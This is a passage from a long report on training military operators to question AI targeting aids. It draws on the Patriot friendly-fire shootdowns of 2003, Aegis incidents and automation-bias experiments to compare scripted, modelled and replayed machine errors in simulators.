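Instructors can't deliberately simulate a fault they don't know about. If no one has discovered that a recognition model mistakes a certain farm trailer for a rocket launcher, no instructor will know to put that trailer in the scene. A simulator that runs the real model might produce the error by accident, but only if the scene happens to include a realistic enough image of the trailer.

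Rasmussen's second reason is that people may foresee a fault without knowing how the system will behave when it happens. In snow, for example, a recognition model could miss vehicles, report vehicles that aren't there, or switch back and forth between two labels. An instructor who guesses wrong will teach operators to watch for the wrong sign.

Finally, a failure stops surprising crews once they have rehearsed it. If every Patriot course includes a false ballistic missile, crews will learn to recognize that one, and they may treat it as a fault that the Army has found and fixed. Hawley and colleagues say a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same trainees, who start to recognize it and play to win. Laboratory studies can help decide how often people should see an aid fail, but someone has to keep writing new failures.

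Hawley and colleagues propose treating each known error as one example of a class. Besides the false ballistic missile of 2003, crews might face a flock of birds, a drone or a track that jumps from one place to another. They should also learn how reliable the system is, why it errs and which situations make errors more likely, so that they can trust it in some conditions and check it in others. Hawley and colleagues admit that even well-prepared operators may not manage this. Selective trust is still a better goal than general suspicion, because a crew that doubts every symbol may fail to stop a real missile.

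### What the Army changed

The first change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defense. They fired no more missiles in that war. The Army later replaced the standby arrangement that had misled the tactical director with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement.

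According to Hawley, crews now also practise on incidents like those of 2003, and instructors teach them to query the system so they can confirm or reject its classification of a track. He thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong. But the courses did not get much longer, and most of the new material was added to the old curriculum.

Hawley's team also tried a different kind of course with soldiers from a Patriot unit. It used separate training equipment, and expert operators coached the trainees through their decisions. Hawley reported positive results in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Units could get the equipment afterwards, but there was little follow-up on the coaching, which the team considered more important.

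In that trial, the team also found that Patriot's embedded simulator, which is built into the real equipment, was a poor place to develop expertise, especially in the middle stages of training. Automation may be part of the reason, because it leaves beginners few simple tasks to start on. A crew that trains on its own vehicle's targeting aid could have the same problem, and may first need to practise recognizing vehicles without the aid.

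Hawley adds that, according to decades of military research, the design of the instruction often matters more than the realism of the simulator. This is probably right for teaching someone to question a label. Realism still matters for machine-learning systems, though, because an unrealistic picture can change which errors the trainee sees.

The evidence on whether the changes worked is discouraging. Hawley's team observed a test of new Patriot software after the test unit had trained from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006. Shootdowns of simulated friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. Poor training of the test unit may explain some of this. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events went off script and operators met situations they had not trained for. He gives no numbers, and his account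 is now almost ten years old, but it fits Rasmussen's warning well, because crews who had learned to handle earlier surprises were still caught out by new ones.

### Would more skepticism have been enough?

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job on warships, but the Navy has organized its crews around human decisions. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that several qualified sailors help to identify a track, and can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. The Navy warned sailors in a 1991 training manual that the IFF equipment may well be faulty. That advice could have helped the Patriot crew that received no IFF response from the Tornado.

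Yet the crew of an Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, made a far worse mistake in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. They needed to believe what the system showed, so more distrust of it would not have helped them.

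After the Vincennes incident, the Navy spent more than ten years studying how to train crews as teams and prepare them for ambiguous situations, so the incident is not a fair test of its current training. But in December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely, as Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown, and a near miss with a second jet, to many problems, some of them systemic. The Navy's approach may well be safer, but it doesn't prevent all such mistakes.

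### How much was training to blame?

Others put less weight on training than Hawley does. The Defense Science Board listed the poor performance of IFF first and the lack of a shared air picture second. Its third item included Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software, along with crews' training to trust that software. Central Command blamed the Tornado's IFF failure and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). British defense minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

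The Patriot's design may also have contributed to the shootdowns. CBS-11 News (2004) reported evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, starts from the view that operator error is a product of the work environment, so reducing it means changing that environment. Hawley partly agrees. He traces the crews' failings to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and warns that the Army too often labels a design problem a training problem and then doesn't fix it.

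For the Tornado, the critics have the stronger case. A working IFF or narrower criteria would have prevented the shot regardless of the crew's training. A better-trained crew would still have had a track with no IFF reply, a poor radio link and very little time. Training looks more important for the F/A-18, where the tactical director could have avoided the launch by knowing what the order would do.

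If operators can't check a label with the equipment and time they have, the weapon is at fault, and training can't make up for it. But a simulator can reveal the problem early if it includes the broken radios and missing codes as well as the wrong label.

### Goals an instructor can observe

"Don't trust the system blindly" is a poor training goal because an instructor can't see whether a trainee has met it. Hawley and colleagues ask for a behavior described clearly enough that an evaluator can tell whether it happened, a standard for judging it, and a scenario event that requires it. The Army already teaches crews one of the goals in the table, to query a track's classification. The other goals are inferences from the two shootdowns and the Vincennes incident.

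| What the operator should do | Event that calls for it | What the instructor records |
|---|---|---|
| Query a track's classification, or check the aid's label against other evidence, before accepting it | A friendly aircraft or vehicle with a hostile label | What the operator checked, and whether the decision fits what it showed |
| State the weapon's mode and what an order will set off | An order to ready the launchers in automatic mode | Whether anyone says that a launcher will fire |
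| Treat a missing friendly signal as unknown, not as hostile | A friendly aircraft with a dead IFF | Whether the operator looks for a second source |
| Keep checking after the decision to fire | A track that changes course after launch | Time until the operator reconsiders or aborts |
| Ask for outside help when the picture is incomplete | A lost link to headquarters | Whether the crew contacts another unit |
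| Accept a correct label and act on it in time | A real missile, or a civilian aircraft that the system identifies correctly | Missed threats, wrongful shots and delay |

With a learned aid, running the neural network on the same picture again will usually produce the same answer, so the operator needs evidence from elsewhere. A tank gunner could look for a turret in the infrared picture, switch to another camera, or ask the crew of a vehicle with a better view.

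Instructors shouldn't insist on a fixed order of checks, because there is often more than one good way to reach a decision. They also need to watch for operators who check out of habit, pressing the query button and then firing regardless of the result. To catch this, an exercise should mix cases where the check confirms the label with cases where it contradicts it, and the instructor should score how the operator responds to the result.

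## Scripting machine errors into an exercise

To practise questioning an aid, trainees need a simulated one that is sometimes wrong. Without using the real recognition model, designers can write each error into the exercise by hand, draw errors from a statistical model of how the aid performed in tests, or replay recordings in which the real aid failed. Each successive method is more realistic but needs more data.

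### A fixed script

Scripted failure injection means making the simulated aid err at moments the exercise designer chooses. The simplest kind is a fixed script, which lists errors with a time or trigger for each, such as "at minute 12, label the truck a launcher".

To script an error, the designer needs a scenario and some idea of what the aid gets wrong, but does not need test data. The designer first decides what behavior trainees should practise, then picks an object for the aid to misread, such as a truck, and writes down the wrong label, the confidence score and how long the error lasts. A trial run shows whether a trainee could notice the mistake with the time and sensors available. Starting the error when the truck comes into the gunner's view is often safer than starting it at a set time, such as minute 12, because a crew that drives slowly may not have reached the truck by then.

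Scripts are inexpensive because they mainly take the writer's time, and researchers have used them for years. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, put participants in a simulated tank crew station and gave them cues from a simulated aid set to either raise many false alarms or miss many targets. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI had marked the faces in a set of photographs. The researchers had actually drawn the boxes by hand, with about as many false alarms (boxes around things that weren't faces) as misses (faces without a box).

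The typical mistake in scripting errors is to place them where they suit the writer. A writer without test data will often scatter them evenly so that trainees can't guess the next one. *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues* (Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the Army's C5ISR Center did this. Soldiers searched simulated infrared scenes for a person with a rifle, and in some trials the cue pointed 1, 3 or 5 degrees away from the target. These errors appeared at random, regardless of how far away the target was or how crowded the scene. Like the random highlights in the checkpoint experiment, they suited the research but would mislead trainees. The terrain was also flat and open, without the buildings and vegetation that tend to make real detectors perform badly.

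### An error model

An error model is a statistical rule, fitted to test data, that determines when the simulated aid errs. The simulator has a list of every object's true position, and the error model turns it into the list the aid would have shown. In the examples in *CoPEM* (2022), the model shifts an object's position or removes the object from the list.

The best public descriptions of how to script machine errors come from work on driverless cars, where engineers want to know how a car behaves when its vision software is wrong. According to *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), a simulator can do without sensor pictures if its error model makes the same errors the real detector would in the same situation. Rendering and processing the pictures would take about ten times as much computation. A gunnery trainer saves less, because the gunner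 still needs a picture.

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, show how to build such a model. They used 1,000 recorded 20-second drives in Boston and Singapore, with the true positions of surrounding objects marked twice a second. They replayed the raw sensor data through the vision software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and logged the objects it reported. They then matched each reported object to a real one within ten meters, and sorted the results by four levels of visibility and by zone in a grid around the car.

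For each condition, they counted how often the software lost an object it had been detecting and how often it found one it had lost. Call the lost state 0 and the detected state 1. If *w*₁₀ is the number of times an object went from detected to lost, and *w*₁₁ the number of times it stayed detected, the estimated chance of losing a detected object at the next step is

*a*₁₀ = *w*₁₀ / (*w*₁₀ + *w*₁₁)

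The chance of finding a lost object, *a*₀₁, comes from the same calculation for objects that start out lost.

The chances of losing and regaining a target determine how long gaps in detection last, which a detection rate alone does not. Suppose an aid reports twice a second and detects a tank 80 percent of the time. If every report is an independent draw, a gap lasts 1.25 reports on average, or about 0.6 seconds. Now suppose that at each report the aid has a 2.5 percent chance of losing a detected tank and a 10 percent chance of finding a lost one. It still detects the tank 80 percent of the time, because 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.025) = 0.8, but the average gap lasts ten reports, or five seconds. The gunner would see the box flicker in the first case and disappear for about five seconds at a time in the second.

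The main difficulty is collecting enough test data. With 12 sectors and four visibility levels, each ten-meter ring around the car has 48 conditions, and each condition needs seven numbers. Where recordings were scarce, Piazzoni and colleagues used data from neighboring zones, giving any zone with no data the average of those around it. This is reasonable for a patch of road ten meters further on but much less so for weather, because an average of summer and autumn data is a poor guide to snow. Weapon developers may have more gaps to fill, since *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) lists limited datasets among the problems of recognizing targets in thermal images.

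*Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) mentions two other sources for an error model: simulated data and engineers' knowledge of the task. Either could fill a gap, but a model fitted to simulated data inherits any mismatch between the simulation and reality.

An error model typically makes only the kinds of error its designers thought to include. Piazzoni and colleagues' model starts from the objects actually present and determines whether the car detects each one, so the car never detects an object that isn't there. A weapon trainer that copied this design would have no false alarms, so its designers would have to add them, along with a table of how often the aid gives each wrong label to each type of vehicle.

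Leaving out a kind of error can change the result. In one simulated test, a pedestrian stepped in front of a car whose only sensor was a camera, and the car came within a meter of the pedestrian in 99.2 percent of 500 runs. The car detected the pedestrian about as often as cars with other sensors did, but it misjudged the pedestrian's position. An error model that reproduced only the detection rate would not have shown this problem.

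### Replaying real failures

The third method shows trainees recorded sensor video together with the output that the real aid produced at the time. The errors and the pictures are both real, which is a big advantage because a vehicle that the aid misses against a warm hillside is also hard for the operator to see. A script can instead put a wrong label on a crisply rendered tank, but trainees will catch that error far too easily.

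Replay needs the sensor recording, the aid's log and a record of what was actually there. Live exercises can supply all three, since training centers already track vehicles. Staff line up the records by time, find where the aid was wrong, and cut clips that begin well before each error. They also need plenty of clips in which the aid was right, or trainees will learn to expect a mistake in every clip.

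The staff should save the aid's output during the exercise rather than run the model on the video afterwards. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) explains that thermal cameras typically measure brightness with 12 to 16 bits per pixel but convert it to 8 bits for display and storage. Engineers generally can't recover the original signal without knowing how the camera converted it. Compression and on-screen text alter the picture further, so the model may fail in different places on the saved copy than it did during the exercise.

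Most of the money goes into collecting and labeling the recordings, and playing them back costs very little. The typical fault of replay is that trainees can't act on their doubts. The recording fixes the camera view, so a gunner can't zoom in or drive to a better position. Replay is therefore better for practicing how to judge a label than how to gather more evidence. The recordings also come from places where the unit has trained, so they seldom show real enemy vehicles.

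### How learned recognizers fail

Lenhard and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested seven detectors from YOLO, a widely used family of neural networks that find objects in images, on thermal video of drones. Their results are some of the most detailed recent evidence on real failures. The detectors were research models trained on public data, so a fielded weapon may have very different error rates, but it could well fail in similar patterns.

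**Errors cluster by condition.** The detector the researchers examined most closely missed 37.7 percent of drones under normal thermal contrast and 65.3 percent during thermal crossover, when the target is about as warm as its surroundings. It missed 12 percent over water but 68 percent in urban scenes. The researchers could not fully separate the effects of contrast and setting, because a city scene may also have low contrast.

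The detector's miss rate also varied with drone size. It missed 71 percent of the smallest drones in the test, but also 69 percent of the largest. It probably missed so many large drones because they made up no more than 1 percent of the examples in the dataset. An operator would therefore be wrong to assume that this detector gets better as a drone comes closer.

Safdar and colleagues describe similar problems in military thermal imagery, where weather, temperature, time of day and long distances make targets of different classes look more alike.

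**Wrong labels can have high scores.** A network computes its label and its score from the same image, so an image that produces a wrong label can also produce a high score. The evidence from thermal recognizers is indirect. When Lenhard and colleagues ran a detector on footage from a different dataset, which showed heat in artificial colors, 97.6 percent of its detections were false. Those false detections had passed the detector's score threshold, but it was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the scores may have been low.

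In the cadet study by Kahn and colleagues, advice came with high or low confidence and could be right or wrong at either level. A trainer can script such errors the same way, but shouldn't use the four combinations equally often. If they were equally common, the confidence score wouldn't help trainees judge whether the advice was right, and they would learn to ignore it even if the real aid's score is useful.

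**Detections flicker.** Motion blur and compression made the detectors miss drones intermittently. In one sequence, the detector lost a drone that was still visible in the following frames, apparently after the camera automatically adjusted its contrast. These misses are evidence that detections can come and go, but not that a label can switch between "truck" and "tank". Piazzoni and colleagues list both among the errors that can develop over time. Scripts tend to keep one wrong label for the whole event, so trainees never have to decide whether a box that blinks on and off marks a real object.

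**Unfamiliar objects get a familiar label.** A recognizer can assign only the classes its developers gave it. The drone detectors had a single class, and one of them repeatedly labeled aircraft as drones. In one picture, it did so while missing the actual drone. It also reported drones where the camera had printed letters on the image. A scriptwriter will think to include a truck that looks like a launcher, but probably won't think of printed letters as a source of error.

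**Several units can be wrong at once.** The seven detectors differed in size and design but had the same training data. In the footage that the dataset classed as building scenes, most of the drones that all seven missed were along the building's facade. Vehicles that run copies of one model have even more in common, although they may view the target from different angles. A crew that doubts a label should therefore ask a neighboring crew what they can see, rather than what their aid shows. If linked simulators generate each aid's errors independently, the second aid will usually be right when the first is wrong, and crews will learn to check one aid against another.

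Designers also can't set misses and false alarms independently if they want a realistic aid. The detector that missed the fewest drones still missed 42 percent of them, and 37 percent of its detections were false. The one examined most closely missed 54 percent, but only 3 percent of its detections were false. A simulated aid with few misses and few false alarms in difficult conditions may be better than any the trainees will use.

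### A worked example

Suppose a detection aid makes 50 errors in 1,000 detections, and 40 of them occur in the 100 detections made when targets and background are equally warm. A designer who knows only the overall error rate writes a script that makes a random 5 percent of detections wrong.

| | Equally warm | All other conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Errors by the real aid | 40 (40%) | 10 (1.1%) | 50 (5%) |
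| Expected errors in the random script | 5 (5%) | 45 (5%) | 50 (5%) |

The totals match, so checking the overall error rate would not reveal the problem. But the script teaches trainees to be equally suspicious in both conditions. They will expect one-eighth of the real error rate when the target blends into the background, and four and a half times the real rate otherwise.

This matters because operators don't have time to check everything. Suppose an operator can examine 100 of the 1,000 labels closely, and a close look always reveals an error. Spreading those checks evenly will catch about 5 of the 50 errors, while using them all on the equally warm scenes will catch 40. The random script gives trainees no reason to choose the second approach.

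A scriptwriter who has seen the first two rows of the table can fix this without an error model by putting 40 errors in the equally warm scenes and 10 in the rest. The writer does need test results broken down by condition, which the aid's developers may have but the training office may not.

Even then, two conditions may be too coarse. Lenhard and colleagues found that detectors also missed drones along the facade in pictures that the dataset did not mark as thermal crossover. They suspect that the building's structure contributed and that the marking missed some cases of low contrast. A script or error model that distinguishes only "equally warm" from "other" will still place errors at random within each group.

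### Errors that begin before the sensor

Sometimes the operator gets a wrong target even though the sensor and the model both work correctly. A scout reports an enemy truck at a crossroads, the truck leaves, and three hours later the aid correctly detects a different truck in the same place. A target list may also describe a building as a barracks years after its use changed.

A US strike killed 156 civilians in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attribute the deaths to people working from outdated information, while officials cited elsewhere also blamed over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, as O'Connor reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties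 often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this type of error.

Error models and replays will usually leave out such cases, because tests of a recognizer compare its labels with what is in the picture, and a recognizer that labels a building as a building passes. These errors are easy to script. The designer changes the date on a report or leaves an old entry in the target list, and the instructor records whether anyone asks when the information was last confirmed. The exercise should include a clue in the picture, such as a playground or a new gate, or someone the trainee can call, because an exercise with neither teaches only that operators can be unlucky.

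As with Patriot's false tracks, instructors can treat each case as an example of a class. For stale data, the classes might be a target that has moved, a place whose use has changed, and a warning stored in a different database.

### What scripts do better

Scripts let instructors control which errors each trainee faces. If one gunner happens to get an obvious error and another a subtle one, their scores aren't comparable. With a script, both can face the same error, and the instructor can repeat it the following week with a different vehicle in a different place. The C5ISR Center's experiment had a similar problem with target positions, because targets closer to where the sensor started would have been quicker to find. The designers therefore varied where the target stood but balanced its positions across the kinds of cue.

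The writer of a scripted error also knows the right answer, whereas in recorded data someone has to establish it and can get it wrong. Lenhard and colleagues found unlabeled drones in public datasets, as well as bounding boxes that barely overlapped a drone or missed it entirely. If a replay is scored against labels like these, a trainee could lose marks for a correct answer.

A script can also include an error too rare to appear in a few hours of recordings. How often trainees should see errors depends on people rather than recognizers, but only scripts and error models let a designer choose that frequency.

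| Failure | Fixed script | Error model | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cluster by condition | If the writer knows the conditions | For conditions in the test data | For conditions in the recordings |
| High score on a wrong label | Yes, but the writer guesses how often | If the test logs include scores | If the aid's log includes scores |
| Flickering detections | Possible, but tedious to write | If the model covers changes over time | Yes |
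| Unfamiliar object in a known class | Only objects the writer thinks of | Only if designers add false alarms and wrong labels | Only objects that were in view |
| Several units wrong at once | Yes, with one trigger for all of them | Only if the units' errors are linked | Only if several units recorded the same scene |
| Outdated target data | Yes | Usually not | Only if staff also saved the target data |

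Finally, a script keeps the classified recognition model out of the trainer, so units can run the exercise on ordinary computers and share it with allies who have no access to the model. But this advantage shrinks as scripts become more accurate, because a good error model effectively lists the conditions in which the weapon fails. That list would be very useful to an enemy, so the military may have to protect it as carefully as the recognition model itself.

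## Deciding how often and in what way trainees see the aid fail

A designer who can script errors must decide which kinds to include and how many of each. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which students supervise a simulated machine with the help of an automated aid. People who have seen the aid fail tend to catch its next failure more often than people who have only been warned. However, they seem to learn mainly about the kind of failure they have seen, and real failures are often too rare to practise on.

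### Warning trainees and showing them

In several of the most useful experiments, students at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. Students could check the aid against the system's own readings, but they had to click on each reading to see it, and they had two side tasks to do at the same time. The aid could fail by raising no alarm when there was a fault or by naming the wrong fault. A targeting aid fails in much the same ways when it misses a tank or labels a farm truck as a launcher.

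Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested silent failures on 24 engineering students. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and warned them to check it. During an hour of training, the aid worked perfectly for half the students and missed two of ten faults for the other half. The experimenter told the second group after every 20 minutes how well they had detected the faults.

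In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 percent failed to react before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen misses in training. The students who had only been warned learned the same lesson from that one miss. When the aid missed another fault a little later, only 22 percent of them overlooked it. Learning from the first miss is more dangerous in combat, where the aid could miss an enemy tank.

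A larger experiment tested how 88 engineering students responded to wrong diagnoses from an aid. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported it, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gave a fuller account. All the students were told that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check it. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before giving every student a wrong diagnosis at the end. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

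| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

A single earlier failure cut the number who followed the wrong advice from 9 of 44 to 2 of 44. The length of the reliable run made no significant difference, which is a little surprising if complacency builds up with good experience. But with 22 students in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

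Checking did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what those readings had shown, four of the five could not report them correctly. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A gunner could do the same by switching to a second camera out of habit and firing without taking in what it showed, so instructors should sometimes pause an exercise and ask what the trainee saw.

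### Learning about one kind of failure

At the end of Bahner and colleagues' test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students followed it. Those who had practised with an aid that sometimes missed faults did no better than the others. The comparison is slightly flawed, because the students who had trained without misses had also encountered two by then.

The students' behavior earlier in the test is better evidence. While the aid was working properly, students who had seen it miss faults in training checked the readings more often in quiet periods, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14 for the other group. But once the aid named a fault, both groups opened only about 60 percent of the readings relevant to verifying it. The training had taught students to look for faults the aid might miss, but not to question the ones it named.

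The Berlin researchers had earlier tried the reverse, training students with an aid that gave false diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues report that this made the students check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them check more in quiet periods. According to Manzey and colleagues, about 21 percent of participants in an experiment of this kind still followed a wrong diagnosis.

In a later experiment that added a delay between training and testing, 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a process-control simulation, with an aid that either worked perfectly, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. A week later, they all worked for three hours with an aid that made both kinds of error. Those who had trained on misses were very prone to accept wrong diagnoses, perhaps because they had learned to expect missed faults but to trust any diagnosis the aid gave. A gunnery course that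 showed trainees only the tanks an aid had overlooked could likewise leave them prone to accept its label when it misidentified a truck.

The pattern is plausible and more than one experiment supports it, but the groups were small. Older work by Muir and Moray, which Bahner and colleagues cite, found the opposite, with distrust spreading from one function of a machine to another. It is also unclear how narrow a "kind" of failure is. The Berlin experiments separate misses from wrong diagnoses, but they can't show whether practice on trucks mislabeled at dusk helps with trucks mislabeled in snow. When people apply what they have learned about an aid's weaknesses to new cases, their predictions can even get worse. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) describes an attempt to teach people where a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, tends to fail. People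 became better at predicting its failures in 10 subject areas and worse in 4.

If a course has time for only one kind of failure, wrong advice may be the better choice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which an aid worked perfectly for several trials and then gave either no advice or wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which made people somewhat less accurate and slowed them down. However, a miss by a targeting aid could be worse than these results suggest, because the gunner may not know there was anything to find.

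### What instructions and a second person add

Showing failures takes simulator time, so a training office might prefer to rely on firm instructions. *Automation* is the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report on NASA-funded experiments with such instructions. Students tracked a target with a joystick and watched gauges and a map, as if flying an airliner, while an aid alerted them when they had to act.

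In one study, 80 students worked with or without the aid. Those with it missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed only 0.2 of the same six. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average, although they knew that the gauges and map were always right. They thought the aid's instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so people can evidently doubt an aid in general and still do what it tells them.

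Skitka then tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they *could* verify the aid's instructions and others that they *must*. A third group learned about the two errors of automation bias and how to avoid them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction.

The order to verify, the prompt on the screen and the second person made no significant difference. Only the lesson about automation bias helped. Students who took it followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after the normal training, but they overlooked just as many unannounced events. The result for pairs may not apply to a tank crew, because the second student also had a sheet of multiplication problems to solve. Still, a commander shouldn't count on a second person to catch the aid's mistakes when both people are looking at the same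 aid.

Telling people about an aid's failures can help, but a general warning is weak. In chest radiography, clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable, according to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. More specific information looks more promising. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) found that people and an AI performed a control task better together when the AI's weaknesses were explained (*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*). For a targeting aid, the equivalent would be to explain why it loses vehicles at dusk.

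### Radiologists and other readers of images

Recent medical studies come closer to a gunner's work because participants have to judge a picture. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 percent.

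This fits the older findings. The radiologists were experts and had the evidence in front of them, but wrong advice still misled most of them. If simulator training begins with a long run of correct labels so that trainees can get used to the controls, they may therefore be learning to follow the aid.

Other studies also found that beginners are more vulnerable, but their results for experts differ. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, including some that the AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of the wrongly flagged scans as normal without the AI and 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers' results didn't change, but nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports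 that wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percent among students and 4.3 percent among qualified radiographers. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found young pathologists the most vulnerable and recommends teaching them early about the AI's limits.

This is another reason for weapon crews to practise recognizing vehicles without the aid first. These studies confirm the problem that the Berlin experiments found by measuring how readers respond to wrong advice. But none of them trained a group of readers on failures first, so they don't show whether that remedy also works for images.

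### The rate problem

If a targeting aid mislabels one object in 50, a gunner who judges 100 labels in a training session will see about two errors. Seeing 20 errors would take about ten sessions, and seeing 20 examples of an error that occurs once in 1,000 labels would take about 200.

The designer can make the simulated aid wrong one time in five, so that a single session contains 20 errors, but this changes what the clues mean. Suppose a blurred outline appears with 60 percent of wrong labels and 5 percent of correct ones. The chance that a label with a blurred outline is wrong is then

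- in training, (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75 percent
- in the field, (0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.05) = about 20 percent

A trainee who learned to reject every label with a blurred outline would be right three times in four during the course but only one time in five afterwards.

Research on airport security supports the same conclusion. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, changing the share of X-ray images that contain a weapon affects how readily people report one, but not how well they tell bags with weapons from bags without. If this also holds for targeting aids, a high error rate by itself would make trainees more likely to call a label wrong, but no better at telling wrong labels from correct ones.

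He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) found something similar in *To Err Is AI!*, a study of 234 online participants who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They judged two sets of ten reviews with advice from an AI that was right eight times in ten. Between the sets, 177 of them practised on eight other reviews, for which the AI was right only half the time, and learned after each one whether its advice had been correct.

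Participants' accuracy fell from 67 to 63 percent after the practice. When they had been wrong and the AI right, they switched to its answer 30 percent of the time, down from 38 percent before the practice. They got no better at resisting wrong advice. They seem to have become more distrustful of the AI in general, and the drop was largest among those who saw its worst cases first. However, changes in reliance did not differ significantly from those in a control group that had no such practice, which weakens the evidence. Tiredness may explain part of the decline.

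A better way to produce more errors is to choose harder scenes. In the earlier worked example, the aid mislabeled 40 percent of the targets that were as warm as their background and 1.1 percent of the others. If equally warm targets make up half of a session, trainees will see errors in about 21 percent of labels, but the error rate in each condition will still match the real aid's. Trainees should be told that such scenes are much less common in the field. None of the experiments described here tested this approach, and it doesn't help with errors that are rare in every condition. A designer has to raise the rate of those errors artificially, and should tell trainees that it has been raised.

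Short drills with many errors can teach trainees the clues that the aid is wrong. Longer exercises with a realistic error rate let them practise staying alert when almost nothing goes wrong. A realistic exercise may contain no errors, which is fine as long as trainees don't come to expect an error in every session.

### How long the effect lasts

The vigilance that frequent failures produce may also disappear once the aid starts working well. The evidence on this is mixed. In the experiment with 88 students, trust dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the students kept checking. Over the two-hour session, those who had seen a failure opened 97 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 percent for those who had not.

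In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a driving simulator, where they could watch videos while the car drove itself. During one 15-minute drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers immediately watched the road more, but by the end of the drive they were watching it no more than at the start. Their trust fell by about a third whether the failure came early or late.

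This may be because anyone in the car can notice a swerve, so a driver risks less by looking away until the next one, whereas a wrong diagnosis looks just like a correct one and only regular checking will reveal it. A mislabeled truck is more like the wrong diagnosis, which is encouraging. But the Berlin students also had explicit instructions to check and no videos to watch, so a soldier on a long night watch may behave more like the drivers.

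The only longer delay in these experiments was a week. After that delay, differences in trust between people who had trained on different failures disappeared during the test. This doesn't show that the trainees had stopped checking the aid. According to slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, trust in automation and dependence on it often correlate only weakly. A refresher schedule should therefore depend on what operators do rather than on how much they say they trust the aid.

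### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments trained gunners or drone operators. Most participants were students, and the groups were often so small that two or three people could change the result. Manzey and colleagues point out that reliance on real automation develops over months or years, while their sessions lasted hours.

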